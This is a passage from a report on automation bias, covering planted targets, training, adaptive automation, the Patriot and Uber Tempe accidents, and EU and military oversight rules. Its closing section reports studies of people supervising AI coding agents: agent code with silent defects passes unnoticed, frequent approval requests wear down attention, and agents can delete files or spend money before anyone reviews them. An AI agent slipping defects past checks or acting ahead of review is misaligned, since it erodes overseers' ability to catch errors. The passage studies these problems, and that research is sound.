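Planting targets counters the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half the images had one, 16% when 1 in 10 did and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Planting targets can also show how well professionals search. Evans and colleagues slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's ordinary reading, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time.

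Among the 8,920 images that the detector in the earlier example left unmarked, only 10 have a target. Adding 172 images with planted targets would raise the share from 1 in 892 to 1 in 50. If the analyst minds missing a planted target as much as missing a real one, the best criterion for reporting a target would drop from 1.1 to −0.4. The hit rate would rise from 46% to 91%, so the analyst would find about nine of the ten real targets instead of four or five.

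But the lower criterion also raises the number of false alarms in the pile from about 160 to about 2,300, and the planted images take nearly an hour and a half to read. That example counted a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. On that basis, four or five extra targets are worth about 450 false alarms, and they cost more than 2,100. An analyst who had already set the right criterion would do worse overall with planted targets. (Real operators usually shift their criterion less than they should, so both the gain and the cost would be smaller.)

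Planting targets makes most sense where operators require more evidence before reporting a target than the people who depend on them would want. This is plausible in much monitoring work, because missing a target usually has no consequences for the operator. Planting changes that, since the software records each planted target the operator misses. The records also let a supervisor estimate what share of unmarked targets an operator finds, which ordinary work doesn't. With 172 planted targets, that estimate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points, provided that the planted targets are as hard to see as the ones the machine misses. If they are easier, the estimate will be too high and the operator will practise finding the wrong kind of target.

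### Training with the machine's failures

Training can correct an operator's belief about how often a machine is wrong. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's experiment, described earlier, people who had experienced missing alarms in training became less complacent about alarms but still accepted wrong diagnoses. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied training for wrong diagnoses in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran the same kind of simulated process plant with an aid that recommended diagnoses, and some of them had seen wrong recommendations in training.

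Those participants checked more of the readings behind each recommendation than people who had only received a warning. But the researchers concluded that the training might not be enough to stop people from following a wrong recommendation. The two studies support training people on each kind of failure separately. A navy that trains analysts to reject boxes around rocks shouldn't expect them to search harder for mines without boxes.

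The benefit of training probably fades once the operator returns to a machine that is nearly always right. Refresher sessions should help, but they take operators away from their work. Training can also make operators check too much. If the machine fails in a tenth of the exercises but only one time in a thousand at sea, an analyst who expects the same failure rate at sea will spend many hours on checks that find nothing. The evidence comes from small laboratory groups, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts in a working crew.

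### Handing work back

Adaptive automation adjusts the machine's share of the work to the operator's state or workload. When the operator's attention fades, the machine hands back some of the work, which should counter mind wandering and the loss of situation awareness.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested the idea with 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers. The controllers supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport for 45 minutes while an automated system did nearly all the work. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a program turned the recordings into a vigilance score.

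In one session the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the program checked the score every five minutes. If the score was mostly low, the controllers had to accept aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand, and they also got questions about the traffic. When the score recovered, the automation took over again.

| | Automation always high | Automation adapted to the score |
|---|---|---|
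| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time that the program classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in the score, first five minutes to last | 49.9% | 21.4% |

The controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner in the adaptive session, which is encouraging because this measure doesn't depend on the score. Their questionnaire answers about workload and stray thoughts did not differ significantly.

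The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used it both to trigger the remedy and to judge it. They calibrated it on a 15-minute trial run, treating the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. But the first five minutes also included two questions about the traffic, so the score may reflect having something to do as much as being alert. If so, controllers who had just received manual work would score higher even if they were no more alert.

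Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure performance, because the controllers had no actions to assess when the automation was at its highest level. They also acknowledge that they had no session in which the automation changed at random times. Without one, the benefit could come from occasional manual work, which a timer could provide without electrodes. Four of the researchers worked for the company BrainSigns, and the team had patented the algorithm behind the score.

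How the operator and the machine hand tasks to each other also matters. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do four tasks at once on a computer: answering warning lights, tuning a radio, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel tanks. A program estimated the total demand of these tasks from moment to moment, using a model of the tasks rather than measuring the pilots' attention. When demand was too high, the program either took over a task or suggested that the pilot hand one over. When demand was too low, it either gave a task back or suggested that the pilot take one.

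Pilots who made the choice themselves understood the situation better. When the simulation paused for questions, they scored 0.84 out of 1 on comprehension, against 0.64 when the program switched tasks without their approval. However, one of the comprehension questions was about which tasks the machine had recently been doing, which a pilot who had flipped the switches would naturally remember. Choosing also adds work, because every suggestion is one more decision for a person who is already busy.

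In Vogl and colleagues' study, pilots who chose the handovers spent 13% of their looking time on the automated fuel task, against 26% for the others. The researchers interpreted this as trust and treated it as a benefit. But they had set the machine to score only about 80% on that task, and less looking is one of the four signs of passivity used in this report. Choosing the handovers may have given pilots a better grasp of how tasks were divided between them and the machine, while also making them check less.

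Half of the sessions included a panel that showed the program's workload estimate and the thresholds at which it acted. In the table of averages reported by Vogl and colleagues, pilots did better with the panel at combining the four tasks (0.80 against 0.63) and at predicting what would happen next (0.63 against 0.29), although the researchers claim the reverse in their text. Only comprehension was better without the panel (0.78 against 0.70). They recommend hiding the panel by default, saying that it increases workload and weakens awareness, but their averages don't support much of that. Their advice to let pilots choose has better support.

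### Watching where the operator looks

A machine can also track where the operator is looking and react when they look in the wrong place. Some partly automated cars use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes, and give a warning if the driver looks away from the road for too long. Others only sense whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, which is a poor substitute because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone.

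The best-documented change in these drivers is that they look at the road less, and a camera can detect that. It can't tell whether a driver who faces the road is taking anything in. Mind wandering does affect the eyes, but Ficarella and colleagues could predict slow responses from eye measures only slightly better than by guessing, so a warning based on these measures would mostly annoy people. A warning about where drivers are looking has a firmer basis, although they may learn to glance up just often enough to silence it.

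In Di Flumeri's experiment, the lower level of automation used an eye tracker to follow the controller's gaze, and the display highlighted any aircraft the controller had not looked at for as long as it took to fly 1.5 nautical miles. For an aircraft at 240 knots, that is about 22 seconds. Faster aircraft are highlighted sooner because their positions go out of date sooner. The highlight also shows the controller which aircraft they have neglected, instead of only telling them to pay attention. The experiment can't show how much this feature contributed, because it was tested together with the manual work.

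The best evidence with professionals comes from the colonoscopy trial described earlier, in which guidance towards the edges of the screen helped doctors find more adenomas in about the same time. Few other remedies made people look at more without slowing them down. But the result may not carry over to still images. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports experiments in which showing people where they had already looked did not help them search. Doctors in the colonoscopy trial instead got a simple instruction about a place they tended to neglect, which may be more useful.

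### Dividing the cases

The remedies so far are meant to make one person look harder at images a machine has already searched. Instead, the person and the machine could search different images, or search the same ones separately, so that neither relies on the other.

The table compares four arrangements for the earlier example of 10,000 images with 100 targets. The machine marks 90% of the images that contain a target and 10% of those that don't. Each person has a d′ of 2, uses the best criterion and takes half a minute per image. The people and the machine make independent errors.

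| | Targets found | False alarms | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything, no machine | 84 | 1,600 | 83 |
| One person reads everything, with marks | 93 | 700 | 83 |
| One person reads only the marked images | 88 | 540 | 9 |
| Person and machine read separately, a second person settles disagreements | 95 | 510 | 102 |

Reading only the images the machine marked finds more targets than a person alone, in about a ninth of the time, but nobody will find the ten targets the machine missed. Having the person and the machine read separately finds the most targets, because the first reader searches without seeing the machine's marks. However, the two disagree on about 2,270 images, and settling those takes another 19 hours, which is more time than the machine could have saved a single reader.

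The comparison is different where two people already read every image, as they do for mammograms in the UK and most of Europe. Reading these 10,000 images twice would take 167 hours, so replacing one reader with a machine would save about 65 hours, even after a person has settled the disagreements. Patterson and Kunar describe a proposal of this kind by Ng and colleagues, who call the machine a "supporting reader". Cymek's experiment with human pairs gives some reason to keep the two readings separate, since inspectors who could not see each other's marks showed no sign of loafing.

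The Swedish MASAI trial tested a mixture of these arrangements on a large scale, using the software's score to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. At least one radiologist still read every image, so the trial's good results don't support leaving unmarked images unread.

Goldenberg and Peled suggested that experienced readers should verify the cases a machine flags and less experienced staff could handle the ones it clears. Patterson and Kunar argue against this for cancer screening, because less experienced readers may depend more on the machine and so miss more of the cancers it doesn't flag. The Nottingham results suggest that swapping the two groups wouldn't solve the problem, since experienced readers also missed many of the unflagged cancers.

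Mine-hunting researchers who worked with Belgian sonar images divided the work by the difficulty of the seafloor instead of by the machine's detections. Under a scheme like theirs, analysts would get stretches of seabed that no program had searched first. If mines were as common there as elsewhere, 1 image in 100 would contain one, instead of 1 in 892, and the analysts would keep practising how to find mines that no program had marked.

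## What a human overseer can be expected to catch

A hospital or navy that puts a person in charge of a detector is counting on that person to catch some of the machine's errors. But the person usually looks after the machine has, so their check is less useful than an independent one would be.

On cancers that the software had missed, the Nottingham radiologists' median hit rate was 71% without its output and 39% with it. Suppose a machine misses 10% of targets and a person then examines every image. If the person finds 71% of the missed targets, 2.9% of all targets get past both (10% × 29%). At 39%, 6.1% do.

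| Who checks the machine's work | Share of the machine's misses found | Targets that get past both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 100 |
| Someone who has not seen its output | 71% | 29 |
| Someone who has seen its output | 39% | 61 |

A planner who tested the overseer alone, and assumed they would perform as well with the machine running, would expect 29 misses per 1,000 and get 61. The overseer still catches 39 of the machine's 100 misses, but that is little more than half of the 71 the planner expected.

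The example borrows its hit rates from ten readers and 14 cancers, and the 10% is made up. It also assumes that the overseer has enough time and never throws out a target the machine has marked. In the letter experiment, people with good cues missed 11% of the Ts that had a circle around them. An overseer who did the same would lose another 99 targets per 1,000, and the pair would miss 160, more than the machine alone. (The overseer would also clear away many false alarms, which the example leaves out.)

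A better machine can improve safety even if it makes the overseer less useful. If an improved detector misses 5% of targets and the overseer trusts it too much to catch any of those misses, 50 targets per 1,000 get past, which is still fewer than 61. Relying on the machine this way works only if someone knows how often it fails in the conditions where people use it. The accidents below happened in conditions for which designers had prepared the machines poorly.

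### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot is an air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft had just begun its descent, and its flight path met the criteria for such missiles. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missile types from all over the world. The crew operating the system saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got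 no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The crew did check for an IFF reply, but the computer's criteria for a hostile missile already included the lack of one, so they only learned the same fact again. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit.

The RAF board of inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise that the Tornado they shot down was friendly. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the US. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

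Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. This agreement made the operators "increasingly confident", according to a military summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

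Agreement among three posts is strong evidence if their errors are independent. If each mistakes one aircraft in 100 for a missile, all three will mistake the same aircraft one time in a million. But if whatever misleads one post also misleads the others, all three will be wrong one time in 100, and their agreement will add confidence without adding accuracy. All three posts here were parts of the Patriot system, and each of the later two knew, or could have known, that another had already reported a missile. The summary didn't explain why a jet had looked to them like something much faster.

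*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the main fighting, two of which were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) compares these shootdowns with about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the Patriot system misidentified only those two as missiles, it was wrong about roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. Yet real missiles were so rare that 18% of the targets crews fired on were friendly aircraft.

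(The true error rate was probably higher. Nobody has published a count of the false tracks on which crews held fire, and the batteries didn't see every flight.)

A crew could therefore go through the whole war without seeing a wrong symbol. Crews also had good reason to trust the machine, because Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine did any damage.

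The US investigation of the Tornado's loss concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions others made years earlier. Designers paid little attention to what work automation left to the operators or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training, which consisted largely of drills, didn't cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

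Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That is sensible for a system that, in the board's view, had been set up for heavy missile attacks and then had to work among many friendly aircraft. But more control alone would have done little for the crew in Kuwait, because they could already have held their fire and had no information that would have given them a reason to.

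### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour with one operator behind the wheel. It was night, but the street lights were on, and the evidence that the machine was wrong was in plain view through the windscreen.

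US accident investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
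| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and expects her to stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
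| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | Begins to steer |

The software detected the woman and tracked her until the crash, but it failed to interpret what it detected. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had told investigators that they occasionally encountered them.

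Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no danger. In an emergency that called for hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she got no signal that it had started. When the delay ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if hard braking would prevent the collision altogether.

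By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures for speed and grip, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, and it was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Full braking at that instant might just have prevented the crash, but no one who first had to notice an alarm and then find the pedal could have stopped the car in time.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond. That would probably have been enough, but with little margin. At the low end of that range, a 2-second glance away could have used up all the available time.

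The operator's lapses were much longer than that. She streamed a video on her phone for the entire trip and looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident on the same stretch of road, during the previous lap of the test route.

The NTSB names the Uber test operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". "Typical" may be misleading, because she watched videos for half an hour, which most drivers of partly automated cars don't do. Uber also banned phones in its test cars and told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel, so she fell short of any reasonable standard for checking. But operators had come to see looking away as safe, since Uber's cars had covered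 the route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB also blames Uber. The company had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

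When Uber resumed testing, it went back to two operators and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It left Volvo's braking on, made its software keep an object's history when the object's classification changed, and gradually removed the one-second delay. Most of these changes reduce the harm when an operator isn't looking, which seems wiser than relying on better operators.

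The two cases call for different remedies. A more attentive operator would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. The crew in Kuwait were already paying attention, and watching the same symbol more closely would not have helped them.

### What the rules ask of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in biometrics, employment, education and migration. A company that supplies such a system must do so in a form that allows the people who oversee it to understand its limits, monitor it for malfunctions and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

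The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks should guard against loafing, but both people start from the machine's proposed match, so it influences them both, much as the same source of error affected both Patriot batteries.

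Awareness of a bias is also a weak defence against it. In the Berlin process plant, a warning about alarms protected operators less than experiencing a failure did. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for placing the duty to make overseers aware of the bias mainly on the companies that supply AI systems, when a system's design and the setting in which people use it both contribute to the bias. It also finds the duty hard to enforce. A regulator can check that a manual contains a warning, but has no obvious way to check whether a tired reviewer remembers it.

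These duties don't apply yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that this regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

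The AI Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes, so it doesn't cover a Patriot battery or a navy's sonar software. US military policy is looser. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) quotes a 2023 Defense Department directive that calls for weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. British policy similarly asks for "context-appropriate human involvement".

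Enemark, a military ethicist at the University of Southampton, takes the word "appropriate" to mean that not just any human involvement is enough. That is a fair reading, but the word doesn't specify how much time or information an operator needs. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had the authority to hold fire but about a minute to use it. Their situation would have satisfied a rule requiring only that somebody be able to step in.

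A United Nations group of government experts has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons. According to Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, the group's draft mentioned automation bias by November 2025, as did a separate political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The group works by consensus, so a single government can hold up an agreement.

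### Whether to require a human in the loop

A human is "in the loop" when a system can't complete its task without a person's participation or approval. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, thinks requiring a human in the loop gives a false sense of security. Putting someone in front of a machine doesn't enable them to catch its errors. It can also add to the load on people already under stress, and so cause accidents that the machine alone would have avoided.

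Kahn's best example is the launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can and their corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells the pilot to stay out of the loop but watch closely, and the pilot remains responsible throughout. Kahn recommends that armed forces put their effort into testing, training and doctrine, and hold commanders accountable for the results.

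A simple calculation shows how a human can add risk, as Kahn claims. Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions, a person can overrule it, and a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no. When the machine is right 99 times in 100 and the person catches half of its errors, the person does more harm than good if they also overrule more than about one in 200 of its correct decisions. Few people are that precise, so Kahn is probably right about machines this good.

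The result for the Patriots is different, because two of their 11 engagements were mistakes. If crews had stopped one of those two launches but also refused to fire at one of the nine real missiles, the number of errors would have been the same. A human veto can be worth having when the machine is wrong that often, provided the crew have something to base it on.

The catapult is also unusually well suited to automation. The computer does one well-understood job in nearly the same way every time, and everyone on deck can see at once if it goes wrong. Target identification varies much more, and people may discover an error only when they find the wreckage. In Kuwait, a commander with a view of the whole airspace might well have had information that the computer lacked.

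Advocates of "meaningful human control" over weapons agree with Kahn that a person's mere presence is worth little, but they conclude that the person needs more than to be present. Enemark considers control meaningful only if someone can override the machine in time to prevent unjust harm. That might require time to check whether the machine has labelled a target correctly or made a sound estimate of the likely damage. He cites the researchers Bode and Watts, who found that some existing weapons work so fast that their operators feel outpaced and overwhelmed.

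Enemark suggests that in the Patriot shootdowns, circumstances probably forced the operators to trust the machine. People who are confused and short of time may feel they have no choice but to believe it. Enemark thinks this undermines their moral responsibility, because they haven't really judged anything. He also considers connecting pilots' brains to computers so that they could keep up with AI-controlled drones, but rejects the idea, partly because it would weaken their moral agency further.

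Kahn expects armed forces to assign responsibility after an accident with an autonomous system, as they do when a ship runs aground. The strongest point against her is that after the Patriot shootdowns, investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules, and the military disciplined nobody over the Navy jet. That may have been just, given how little the crews knew. But if nobody further up answers for the design and training either, having a human in the loop has neither protected the pilots nor ensured that someone is held responsible.

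The practical difficulty for Enemark's side is that operators have a minute at most to respond to an incoming missile, so a rule that demands a real check of every target will forbid the weapon in some situations. Some supporters would accept that for attacks, but it is much harder to accept for a battery defending its own crew, and both shootdowns happened in defence.

### People who supervise AI agents

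Some operators now supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing software. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. People fixed 28% of these silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. A visible failure made them more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task straight after one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This closely resembles machine-aided perception, where people treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI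 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Findings on early quitting and attentional tunnelling carry over less well, because they concern searching a picture. A programmer who doubts the code can also run it on a new example, whereas a sonar analyst can't recover an echo that a filter has deleted. Programmers also know what they asked for and can compare it with the result. However, agents can delete files or spend money before anyone has looked, and they produce intermediate steps faster than a person can read them. The size of the problem in daily work is also uncertain, because a third of the tasks in the experiment contained a silent defect, far more than the share of images with a target in most monitoring jobs.
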